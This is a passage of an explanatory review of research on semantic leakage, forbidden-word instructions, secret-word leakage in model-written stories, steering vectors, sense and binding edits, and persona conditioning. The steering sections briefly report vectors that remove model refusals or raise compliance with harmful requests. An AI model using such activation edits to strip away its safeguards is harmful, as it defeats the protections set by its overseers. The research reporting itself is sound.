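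One reason is that sensible repetition counts as leakage. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that describes a house painted green and then asks what a woman saw. "Green house" is a reasonable answer, but it raises the score. Smilga tested four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that leakage tended to increase with size, though not steadily. The smallest model often wrote the same continuation whatever colour the prompt mentioned. A low Leak-Rate is therefore not always an improvement, because it can mean that a model is ignoring its context.

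### Henry's koalas and Michael's dinner

The school bus driver answer may come from a crude form of story understanding rather than word association. The model may be building a picture of one man and giving too much weight to the hint about yellow. Chen and colleagues tested this by stating one person's taste in animals and asking about another person.

They wrote 246 prompts in three versions. The first used a pronoun throughout, the second used one name throughout, and the third named two people, as in the prompt about Henry and Michael. They tested nine models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. If models leaked only because they were building a profile of one person, the Leak-Rate should have fallen to about 50% in the third version. It stayed well above that in all nine models, and four of them leaked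 more when the prompt was about two people than when it was about one.

The researchers then applied the same idea to gender. They chose 124 concepts (places, jobs and activities) that people stereotypically associate with women or men, such as cosmetics stores and hardware stores. For example, someone shopped at a cosmetics store in the direct version of a prompt and walked past it in the indirect version. The model then guessed the person's gender. In the indirect version, concepts associated with women raised the proportion of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all the concepts, the indirect versions shifted the guesses 73% as much as the direct versions did.

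For the four base models, Chen and colleagues also looked at the next-token probabilities straight after the first sentence, before any question about gender. They added up the probabilities of female words such as "she" and of male words such as "he", and calculated

shift = ln(P(female) / P(male)) with the concept − ln(P(female) / P(male)) without it

They reversed the sign for concepts associated with men, so a positive number always means a shift towards the stereotype.

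| Shift | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Indirect | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Indirect as a share of direct | 92% | 88% | 78% | 63% | 81% |

A shift of 0.66 multiplies the odds by e^0.66, or about 1.9. If "she" and "he" had been equally likely, this shift would raise the share of "she" from 50% to 66%, while the average direct shift would raise it to 69%. Chen and colleagues call this effect associative gender bias. Most tests for gender bias would miss it because they attach the stereotype to the person in question.

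### What two-sentence prompts leave open

This is the most direct test so far of whether output follows word association or the story, and it rules out that leakage is only the result of models trying too hard to describe one person. It does not show that the models confused Henry with Michael, because nobody asked them who liked koalas, and research on boxes and their contents suggests that models can usually keep such simple facts apart. The result therefore supports step 5 more than step 2.

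The prompts are also so short that they contain little besides the koalas. A person finishing Michael's sentence might wonder why the writer had mentioned koalas, because writers rarely mention things for no reason. Chen and colleagues did not give the task to people, so there is no human score for comparison. In a novel, thousands of other words would also influence the continuation. The researchers kept the prompts short so they could trace any shift to a single concept, and they leave longer texts to future work.

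Some of the indirect prompts carry real information too. In one, someone saw an online advertisement for the store. Advertisers aim cosmetics mainly at women, so "female" is a much more sensible guess there than for someone who just walked past. The 73% is an average over both kinds of prompt, so part of it may reflect reasonable inference, although such inference is unlikely to explain the koala result.

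### Why "do not use the word Paris" fails

A prompt that forbids a word normally has to name it, and naming the word could make the model more likely to use it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 prompts, such as "The capital of France is ___", that each have one obvious answer. The model gave one-word answers to each prompt, 16 times with an instruction not to use the obvious word and 16 times without that instruction.

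Rana first measured the probability, P₀, that the model would produce the obvious word when nothing forbade it. P₀ predicted well how often the model would still use the word when it was forbidden.

| P₀ | Prompts | Answers with the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 44% |

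A logistic curve summarizes the trend:

P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

Here σ is the function that word2vec uses to turn any number into a probability. For a word with P₀ = 0.9, the sum in brackets is −0.47, and the formula gives a 39% chance of a violation. For P₀ = 0.1, it gives 6%. The curve describes averages, and individual prompts vary widely around it.

Even in the bottom row of the table, where the model would otherwise have used the forbidden word at least 80% of the time, the instruction works more often than not. The task is also unusually hard because the model can give only one word. If it cannot say "Paris", it has no good answer left, whereas a longer reply could mention the city on the Seine. The failures are predictable, as step 5 requires, but P₀ reflects everything the model has learned about the context, including the fact that Paris is the capital of France, so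 the model's tendency to use the forbidden word does not come from word co-occurrence alone.

Paying more attention to "Paris" than to "Do not" cannot be what causes the model to fail. When it was about to answer, the model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of the prompts where it failed, but also in 93% of those where it succeeded. Rana had not checked the successes in the first version of the paper.

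Successes and failures diverge in the last six of the model's 28 layers. Among prompts with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the final probability of the word without the ban was almost the same in both groups, at 0.93 and 0.94. With the ban, it fell to 0.22 in successes but only to 0.86 in failures. In both groups, the feed-forward networks in these layers pushed towards the forbidden word and attention pushed against it. In failures, the feed-forward push was stronger and the attention push was weaker.

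Rana then replaced the activations at the answer position in one late layer with those from the run without the ban. In successes, this raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38, which confirms that these layers carry the effect of the ban. In failures, it lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the ban had been making the word more likely. Part of the difference between the groups is unavoidable, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the forbidden word ends up probable.

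The model's top answer broke the rule for 624 of the 2,500 prompts. In 40% of these failures, the ban had clearly lowered the word's probability, but not enough. In 33% it had made little difference, and in 27% it had raised the probability. The ban also backfired in this way in 13% of successes, or about one prompt in six overall when failures are included. Backfiring was typical only where P₀ was low, and failures were rare there.

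### Two studies of white bears

In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed that people who try not to think of a white bear can end up thinking of it more. Two studies that looked for the same effect in language models reached different conclusions, largely because they compared different things.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, used prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of filler. They measured the probability of "sheep" in nine models with up to 20 billion parameters. The word was much more probable soon after the ban than after the longest fillers, except in GPT-OSS-20B, where the effect was tiny or reversed. They call this the white bear effect. However, the prompts with long fillers also contain the ban, only further back, so the comparison cannot separate the effect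 of forbidding a word from the effect of having just used it. Even a request to include sheep might make the word more probable for a while. Several of the models were also base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, made the comparison missing from the first study. For example, they asked models to describe an arctic environment and added either nothing, a request to include a white bear, or a ban on mentioning one. They used probes to measure how clearly the concept appeared in the models' activations. In one set of tests, the ban described the bear as a large white arctic mammal without naming it. The table gives the average probe score, where 1 indicates complete confidence that the concept is present.

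| Model | Not mentioned | Described and forbidden | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

A forbidden concept therefore remains readable, but less so than one the model has to include. A true white bear effect would reverse the last two columns, and the researchers found this reversal only in places, such as a few early layers. Some readability is expected, since the prompt describes the concept and a model has to represent what it must avoid.

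The evidence that forbidden concepts affect the text is weaker. On average, Llama's descriptions were slightly closer in meaning to a concept such as white bears when it was forbidden (a similarity of 0.285) than when nothing was (0.273). But forbidding something unrelated, such as flowers, apparently brought them closer still (0.297). The paper also reports that the forbidden words never appeared under a ban, but the researchers had removed texts that contained them. Of 408 texts with a direct ban, 33 are missing from the results, so the words could have appeared in as many as 8%.

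### Secret words in stories by leading models

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) tested seven larger models, including some of the best available in early 2026. They gave each model a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story on any subject. The secret word never appeared in a story, but its theme often did. When the secret word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about someone who finds an old stringed instrument and draws a bow across it.

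To measure this, a second copy of the model read two stories with different secret words and chose the one whose secret word was, for example, "violin". Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. In a second condition, the writer had to avoid any theme or image associated with the word.

| Writer | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid its themes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
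| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

A score far below 50% also reveals information about the secret word, because the reader's choices can be reversed. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to avoid the themes of "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives too fast. The reader then tended to pick the other story, and reversing its choices for GPT-5.4 would have given the right answer 91% of the time. Only DeepSeek's stories scored close to 50% in this condition. However, the stricter instruction made the exact word harder to guess. With up to 20 tries, the reader named it for only 2 of 210 stories, compared with 45 of 210 under the ordinary instruction.

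Step 5 predicts the drift towards violins, but not the move away from patience. A program that only associated words would drift towards patience whether the prompt requested the theme or banned it. These models took account of the ban, but applied it too strongly.

Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models make more use of the prompt and can write a wider variety of stories, so a small influence can decide whether the story is about an office or an orchestra. As with Chen's prompts, though, the prompt contained little else that could influence the story. Leakage also depended on how much freedom the task allowed. Short jokes showed no leakage, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words.

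*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, across eight models, those that most strongly avoided outputting a secret value also revealed the most about it in their output (rank correlation 0.95). In the same way, a person who lists random digits but never says seven reveals something by leaving it out. The correlation mainly reflects a gap between three leaky models and five resistant ones, and there was no clear pattern among the three leaky ones. In another model, OLMo 3 32B Think, later stages of training increased leakage, which fits the earlier finding about instruction tuning.

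### Resnik's argument that bias is built in

If a model learns stereotypes from which words occur together, careful prompt wording may never remove them. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) argues the general point with three facts about nurses. They work in healthcare, they often wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal party. The first is part of what "nurse" means. The second happens to be true and is harmless to use. The third is also statistically true, because most nurses are women, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit.

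1. Pretraining rewards a model only for matching the probabilities of human text.
2. All three facts appear in text in the same way, through the words that occur around "nurse".
3. The model therefore has no basis for telling them apart.
4. Later training on human preferences cannot repair this. It has to keep the model close to its pretrained state, or the model loses much of what makes it useful.

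Resnik adds that a model learns from long chains of indirect associations, so removing one link may leave many others. The circle of months remained after its direct links were removed for much the same reason. Resnik also cites a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, in which models described African Americans in positive terms but still showed prejudice against people who wrote in African American English.

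The third step is the weakest. The proof by Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen shows that, under certain conditions, which sentences entail others can be inferred from the probabilities of texts. It is nearly contradictory to describe a nurse as never having worked in healthcare, but not to describe one as wearing a suit, and what people write reflects this difference. So text can contain evidence that separates the first fact from the other two. It also contains many arguments about which generalisations are unfair, and these could help to separate the second fact from the third.

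Resnik accepts that no one has proved that models fail to learn these distinctions, but thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that models do learn them. Resnik does not think correct answers are enough, because a model can answer correctly and still be biased. This is a good reason to distrust the answers, but it does not show that the model lacks the distinctions.

Resnik also responds to several other objections. One is that people are biased too. Resnik replies that societies have long experience of recognizing and guarding against human prejudice, but little experience with models. Another is that there is little evidence of harm outside the laboratory. Resnik looked for systematic studies and found very few, but argues that other industries have to act on evidence of potential harm. A third is that the argument assumes models are pretrained only on a huge, unselected mass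 of text. Resnik agrees that the conclusion could change if pretraining changed. Developers of many leading models have already added images and other material.

The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that pretraining gives models harmful associations along with useful ones, and that later training does not reliably remove the harmful ones. For example, instruction-tuned models made the gender guesses too.

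### What prompt writers can do

The safest remedy is to leave out anything that should not affect the answer. A word that is not in the prompt cannot leak from it, and forbidden concepts were much easier to detect in a model's activations than absent ones. This applies especially to secrets, because most of the models that Holtzman and West tested revealed theirs under either instruction. If a secret has to be included, it is harder to identify in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) than in the user's message. This was true of all five models in that comparison. For DeepSeek, accuracy was 78% when the secret was in the system prompt and 94% when it was in the user's message.

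Leaving a word out of the prompt is not enough when the model would use it anyway. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison of remedies. Two small models played the Italian version of Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using five closely related ones. The table shows how many descriptions followed the rules for 194 cards. "Reasoning" means that the model wrote out its thoughts before answering.

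| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words not mentioned | 34% | 25% | – |
| Prompt names and forbids them | 91% | 72% | 97% |
| A program blocks them in advance | 98% | 82% | 92% |
| A program removes them as they appear | 96% | 82% | 87% |

Naming the forbidden words in the prompt worked well, even though they are the words that association would suggest. It probably worked better here than in Rana's experiment because a description, unlike a one-word answer, can be phrased another way. Reasoning helped considerably. Editing the model's activations, which the next section covers, reached only 56%.

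Blocking words with a program was the most reliable method for Gemma, and nearly all the remaining failures were descriptions that included the answer itself. Blocking can be too broad, though. One card forbade an Italian phrase containing the words for "for" and "the", which led the program to ban 2,171 tokens. Even so, blocking did not make the text less informative: people who read the descriptions guessed the word 38% of the time with blocking and 23% with a plain instruction. Only eight people took part, and they guessed the word from each other's descriptions at least 85% of the time. Rana recommends also checking the finished text when a word must never appear.

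Prompt writers are often advised to say what to do instead of what to avoid, or at least not to name the forbidden thing. Rana proposes banning a whole category, as in "Do not mention any cities", and Mann and colleagues suggest telling the model to focus on something else, but neither study tested its suggestion. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiment, describing a concept without naming it left the text about as close to the concept as naming it did. The advice is plausible for words the model was already unlikely to use, because naming those words tends to backfire. There is little reason to expect it to help with words like "Paris", which the question itself makes likely.

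Holtzman and West tested a decoy, an instruction to focus on a second word instead of the secret one. For Llama 4, the reader's success with the real secret fell to 51%, about the level of guessing, but the decoy leaked at 71%. DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.6 improved by 16 to 19 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not improve. A decoy may be useful when it does not matter if the second word shows.

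A stricter format can also help. Four of the five models that wrote five-paragraph essays revealed almost nothing about their secrets, although the essays were nearly as long as the stories. The exception was Llama 4, which chose to write about live music when its secret was "violin".

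## Controlling output by changing internal vectors

A prompt can influence a model's activations only through its words. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can also change the activations directly. The simplest way is to add a steering vector, a direction that makes the output show more or less of some property. Researchers have made steering vectors for many properties, including truthfulness, flattery and refusal. The method requires no retraining, but it does not always work better than a prompt, as the Taboo experiment showed.

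Steering vectors come from averages over texts, so they also pick up whatever usually accompanies the property in those texts. Step 5 of the argument predicts this kind of weakness.

### Making a steering vector

Suppose that someone wants a model to write more formally.

1. Collect some formal texts and some informal ones.
2. Run them through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for each group, and subtract the informal average from the formal one.
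4. While the model is writing, add a multiple of the result to its activations at that layer.

In symbols,

v = average(formal) − average(informal)

new a = a + s × v / |v|

where a is an activation vector, |v| is the length of v and s is the strength. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, set s to a multiple of the average length of the activations, so that the strength is relative to their normal size.

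The choice of activations to average also matters. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared different sources of activations in three instruction-tuned models and kept everything else the same. Steering worked best with activations from moments when the model was about to produce or continue the behaviour. It was not enough for the behaviour to appear somewhere in the text, so a good steering vector encodes more than which words were present.

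### Two properties in one direction

Formal letters tend to be polite. Suppose that activations have only two numbers, one for formality and one for politeness, and that each is 1 if a letter has the property and 0 if not. If 8 out of 10 formal letters are polite but 2 out of 10 informal ones are, the average activation is (1, 0.8) for formal letters and (0, 0.2) for informal ones. The difference is (1, 0.6). Adding twice this difference to an activation of (0, 0) gives (2, 1.2), so the output becomes more polite as well as more formal. If both groups of letters were equally polite, the difference would be (1, 0), and adding it would change only formality.

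Balanced texts do not help if the directions for the two properties overlap inside the model. Suppose the direction for formality is (1, 0) and the direction for politeness is (0.6, 0.8). Moving the activation 2 units towards formality then also moves it 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 units towards politeness. Subtracting the politeness component from the formality direction leaves (0.64, −0.48). Adding this vector instead has no effect on politeness, but it adds only 64% as much formality.

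Learned co-occurrence can produce this kind of overlap. In the simplified word2vec that Karkada and colleagues analysed, words that occur together more often than chance tend to get vectors with a positive dot product. Moving along one of these vectors therefore also means moving partly along the other. Something similar may happen with properties such as formality and politeness in a large language model, but the evidence is indirect.

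Hiramatsu and colleagues describe two earlier cases in which changing one property unexpectedly changed another. A vector for happiness made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and steering towards awareness of gender bias made age bias worse. To separate such properties, they matched each activation from the texts with the property to the most similar activation from the texts without it, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a small sparse autoencoder on thousands of these differences. It split a vector for unsafe responses into several parts, some of which made the model refuse requests. Removing those parts changed the model's behaviour in the way their labels suggested.

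### Predicting whether steering will work

Two studies published online in February and April 2026 looked for ways to predict whether a vector would work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) used 36 sets of questions about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. Each question had one answer that showed the behaviour and one that did not, so each question provided one activation difference. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions. When they point in different directions, their average represents them poorly. For example, (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), which resembles neither. Steering was also more reliable when the vector cleanly separated the activations for the two kinds of answer.

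Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a bad approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. The wording of the training prompts mattered less, since seven types of prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to the activations at an earlier layer to see which token they would predict. The more often the logit lens found the right answer at a concept's best layer, the more steering could change the answer. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the rank correlation between the logit lens's accuracy and the effect of steering was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. For continents, the logit lens was right about 70% of the time, and steering raised the probability of the chosen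 answer by 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B. For whether a number is odd or even, the logit lens was right less than 5% of the time, and steering typically raised the probability by less than 0.01.

The logit lens also helps with choosing a layer. People often steer at the middle layer, but in Gemma 2 2B, steering factual answers worked only in later layers. At the middle layer, a trained nonlinear probe could already recover the facts, but the logit lens could not. The correlation between logit lens results and steering success is partly due to how they are measured, because both tests depend on how well activations line up with the output vectors of particular tokens. The tests also covered only one-token answers, whereas a property like formality affects a whole text and has no single token to check.

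### Vectors that do the opposite

A vector can distinguish texts with a property from texts without it, yet suppress that property in a model's output when added to the model's activations. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such vectors in the attention heads of three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Earlier research had found that steering can backfire on individual prompts, mostly with vectors that detect the property poorly. The vectors in the 2026 study detected it well but consistently backfired on average.

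The usual method for steering attention heads picks the heads that detect a property best and adds a vector to each. If some of the vectors have the opposite of the intended effect, they weaken the overall effect. Torop and colleagues found these vectors by steering one head at a time and checking later heads that also detect the property. They reversed a vector's sign if it weakened the signal in the later heads. This improved steering in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%.

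A head that normally counteracts a property would behave like this, but Torop and colleagues do not establish the cause. Their result is a reason not to assume that activations that reliably accompany a behaviour also produce it.

### Measuring the side effects

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects much more broadly. They used five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to remove refusals, reduce made-up or contradictory answers, or reduce bias. After each change, they tested the models on the other behaviours in a collection of 18 datasets. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

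entanglement = √(average of the squared changes in the other scores)

Squaring the changes prevents increases and decreases from cancelling out. For example, changes of +10, −10 and +2 percentage points give 8.2, while their ordinary average is about 0.7.

Reasoning was hardly affected, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours, such as not flattering the user, declined most, and in the worst case a score fell by 76%. Removing refusals sometimes made models up to 26% worse at judging simple moral questions. Steering against made-up answers shifted political opinions by up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another.

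The opposite political shifts are hard to explain by word association alone. If text generally linked accuracy with one side of politics, models trained on similar text should have moved the same way. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so unrelated concepts have to share space. The side effects depended on the combination of model, method and target, which fits poorly with the claim in step 5 that the misfires are predictable.

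Some methods can limit the side effects of steering. By default, the researchers rejected any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled. Another method is to steer only when a prompt's activations resemble those of prompts that need it. This reduced side effects for refusals but worked badly for bias, because the bias questions looked too much like ordinary prompts.

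### Following the curve

Adding a vector moves activations in a straight line, but the activations for some sets of concepts lie on a curve. The seasons, for example, lie on a circle, with winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67).

The midpoint of the straight line from winter to summer is (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which is equally far from all four seasons. If the output is the season whose vector has the highest dot product with the current point, it switches from winter to summer at the midpoint without ever being spring. On a path around the circle, the halfway point is spring.

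Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found the same thing in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for questions with the same answer. Then they fitted a smooth curve through the averages to estimate the activation manifold, the curved region that the model's natural activations for the days occupy. They fitted a second curve to the probabilities that the model assigned to each day.

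Steering in a straight line made the output jump between non-adjacent days, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the middle of some paths, unrelated tokens became more probable than any single answer of the correct kind. Steering along the curve instead made the most probable answer pass through the days in order.

They also measured how well distances between activations matched distances between outputs, and how far steering moved the outputs from the model's natural ones. Lower numbers are better in the last two columns of the table.

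| Task | Correlation along the curve | Correlation in a straight line | Straying along the curve | Straying in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The researchers also checked this in reverse. They searched for activations that would make the output pass through natural probabilities, without using the location of the activation curve. The resulting paths followed the curve much more closely than straight lines did, though not perfectly.

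The method also works for some patterns that a model learns from the prompt. In one experiment, researchers placed arbitrary words on a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long sequence of words produced by random steps between neighbours. The model's activations came to form a curved sheet with the same layout as the grid. Moving along the sheet could change either the row or the column without changing the other. The model must have learned this layout from which words followed which in the prompt, because the words had no such relation in ordinary text.

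Both kinds of path start and end at the same points, so the curve matters mainly for stopping partway or keeping the output natural throughout. Fitting the curve also requires a set of concepts whose arrangement is known, and no one has an ordered list of degrees of formality, for example.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general remedy that needs no such list. Strong steering can push activations so far from their usual range that the text breaks down into repetition, as in "the determination of the method for the determination of the method". Luo, Feng and colleagues trained a separate network on a billion activations from ordinary web text. After steering, they add random noise to an activation and use the network to remove it, which pulls the activation back towards its usual range. In their tests, this made the text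 more fluent at the same strength of steering effect.

### Sense vectors in Backpack models

It is also possible to control a model through its word vectors. This is difficult in a transformer because every layer reworks them, so the effect of an edit depends on the context. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, designed a model to avoid this problem. It gives each word 16 fixed sense vectors and calculates the output vector at position i as a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words so far:

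oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ Cₗ(xⱼ)

Here Cₗ(xⱼ) is the l-th sense vector of the word at position j. An ordinary transformer calculates the weights α from the whole text, and they are never negative. Context can therefore change how much a sense vector contributes, but not which words it makes more likely.

One sense vector for "science" favours "fiction" and "denial" as continuations, another favours "replication", and a third favours "settled", so the senses do not match those in a dictionary. For many professions, sense 10 carried a gender stereotype. In prompts such as "My CEO said that", the more probable of "he" and "she" was on average 4.34 times as probable as the other. Removing sense 10 from the profession reduced this ratio to 2.88, and choosing how much to remove for each profession reduced it to 2.16. A similar edit to an ordinary transformer's word vectors only reduced the ratio from 7.02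 to 6.72.

The researchers also replaced the part of the "MacBook" vectors that pointed to Apple with one that pointed to HP. The model then continued a sentence about the MacBook with "but HP has continued with its Linux-based computing strategy". Changing which words go together does not determine how they are related. The edit brought HP into the text, but the sentence contrasts HP with the MacBook instead of making HP its manufacturer.

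The largest Backpack in this work had 170 million parameters and predicted text about as well as a transformer with 124 million, but it did worse on a grammar test. The researchers did not know whether the design would work at larger sizes.

### Training a new word

A more recent method adds a word to an existing model's vocabulary. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) proposed training a vector for an invented word without changing the model's other parameters. If nobody uses the word, the model's output doesn't change.

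*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Gemma 3 4B. The paper explicitly bases the method on the distributional hypothesis, because the new word gets its meaning only from the responses that follow it.

1. Give the invented word the vector of a neutral word, such as "accurate".
2. Add "Give me a ___ answer" to hundreds of questions, with the invented word in the blank.
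3. Pair each question with a response that has the desired property and one that does not.
4. Adjust the new vector to make the first kind of response more probable and the second kind less probable.

The table shows how far the trained word moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the examples. Figures above 100% mean the model went further than the examples. The last column shows the effect of replacing the invented word with the model's own description of it.

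| Property | Invented word | Model's description |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% |
| Average of all seven properties | 92% | 83% |

The descriptions are surprisingly good, considering that the training included no definitions. But some of the synonyms the model suggested were strange, such as "lack" for a word that meant a one-sentence answer. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4, though Gemini had never been trained on the invented word. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* notes that asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer does not produce the same terse tone.

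Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. A person can see some connection between lacking something and brevity, but would probably not understand the request. The example supports step 4 of the argument at least slightly, because the word affects the models in a way an ordinary reader would not expect.

### Editing who likes koalas

All of these methods control properties of the output, such as formality, topic or length. Ablating features linked to narrative, which made Llama's output less like a story, also controls a property. But "Henry, not Michael, likes koalas" is a relation. Adding a vector for koalas would make koalas more prominent, but it would not assign them to Henry. Adding vectors for both Henry and koalas would not help much either if the text already mentions Michael, because a sum does not record which vectors belong together.

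Models can keep track of such pairings, as the tests with boxes showed. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that a model adds matching tags to the activations of things that belong together. If Henry likes koalas and Michael likes pandas, "Henry" and "koalas" would share one tag, and "Michael" and "pandas" another. Swapping the tags on the two animals should then make the model answer that Michael likes koalas. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) traced the tags to a direction that encodes the order in which the pairs appear, and found that editing activations along this direction could change the pairings.

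In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied longer texts that say several things about each person. In one example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the activations for the cities formed a rough grid, with the position of the person in the text (first or second) along one direction and the position of the relation (origin or residence) along the other.

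To test whether the models use the grid, the researchers gave "Sean to Phoenix" as an example and asked for the city that matches Jose, which is Austin. They then shifted the activation for "Phoenix" in the question by one step along the relation direction. As expected, this lowered the score for Austin and raised the score for Berlin. They also edited the person's position, which is the change needed for Henry and Michael, and report that edits along the grid systematically changed the models' predictions. Disturbing the activations along the grid made the models much less accurate, while disturbing them in random directions had little effect.

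Another test examined whether stereotypes affected how the models tracked pairings. In a text where the nurse is male and the CEO is female, for example, the researchers could read from the activation for "female" that it belonged to the CEO. This worked in 94% of cases that contradicted the stereotype and 95% of those that matched it, so the models tracked the pairing almost regardless of word association. However, the texts were artificial, and the grid's position varied by subject, so an edit fitted to texts about cities needs adjusting before it works on texts about jobs.

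Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) had less success in *A Bag of Concepts?*, where they tried to change who did what in sentences such as "the doctor treats the nurse" by pushing activations along a direction linked to a person's role. In two of three models, this changed how likely the model was to name the doctor as the one who gave the treatment, but it did so in much the same way whether the doctor or the nurse had given it. Suppose the log-odds of answering "doctor" are 3 when the doctor gave the treatment and −3 when the nurse did. A push that changes them to 4 and −2 makes "doctor" more likely in both cases without exchanging the roles.

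Pushing along a direction for someone who was not in the sentence affected the gap between the two sentences about as much. This suggests that an edit can change a model's output without changing the pairing it represents. But the edits may have been too weak, since a separate check of the editing method failed in all three models. Removing the ten most active word-related directions did damage the pairings in one model, Gemma 3 27B, where accuracy on roles fell from 99% to 74%.

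Even a successful edit of this kind works in fewer texts than a vector for formality, which someone can add while the model is writing almost anything. An edit along the grid moves a fact from the first person introduced to the second, so whoever makes it has to know whether the text introduced Henry or Michael first.

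## Controlling output through stories and characters

The methods described so far steer a model with single words or single properties. People also steer models by describing a scene or a character and letting the model fill in the details. If models only associated words, describing a scene should work no better than listing the words that belong to it.

### Setting a scene for a base model

A base model continues text, so a request to explain the moon landing may produce only more requests. A prompt works better if it is the opening of a document in which the explanation would come next, such as a page from a children's encyclopedia headed "How people landed on the Moon". In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues turned a base model into a simple chatbot this way. They gave it fourteen conversations in which an assistant was helpful, followed by a new question, so the most probable continuation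 was another helpful reply.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this as conditioning. The model's parameters stay the same, but the scene makes some situations more probable than others, and the model predicts words that fit them. The paper compares a base model to an author who has to understand the characters. In its example, Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the story by having David give her a lukewarm reference. This fits what each character wants and knows, but rivalry at work is a common plot, so a familiar script might be enough to produce the same continuation.

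### The assistant as a character

According to the persona selection model, chat training makes one character the default. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many personas, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Later training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies users read. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like:

P(character | example) ∝ P(character) × P(response | prompt, character)

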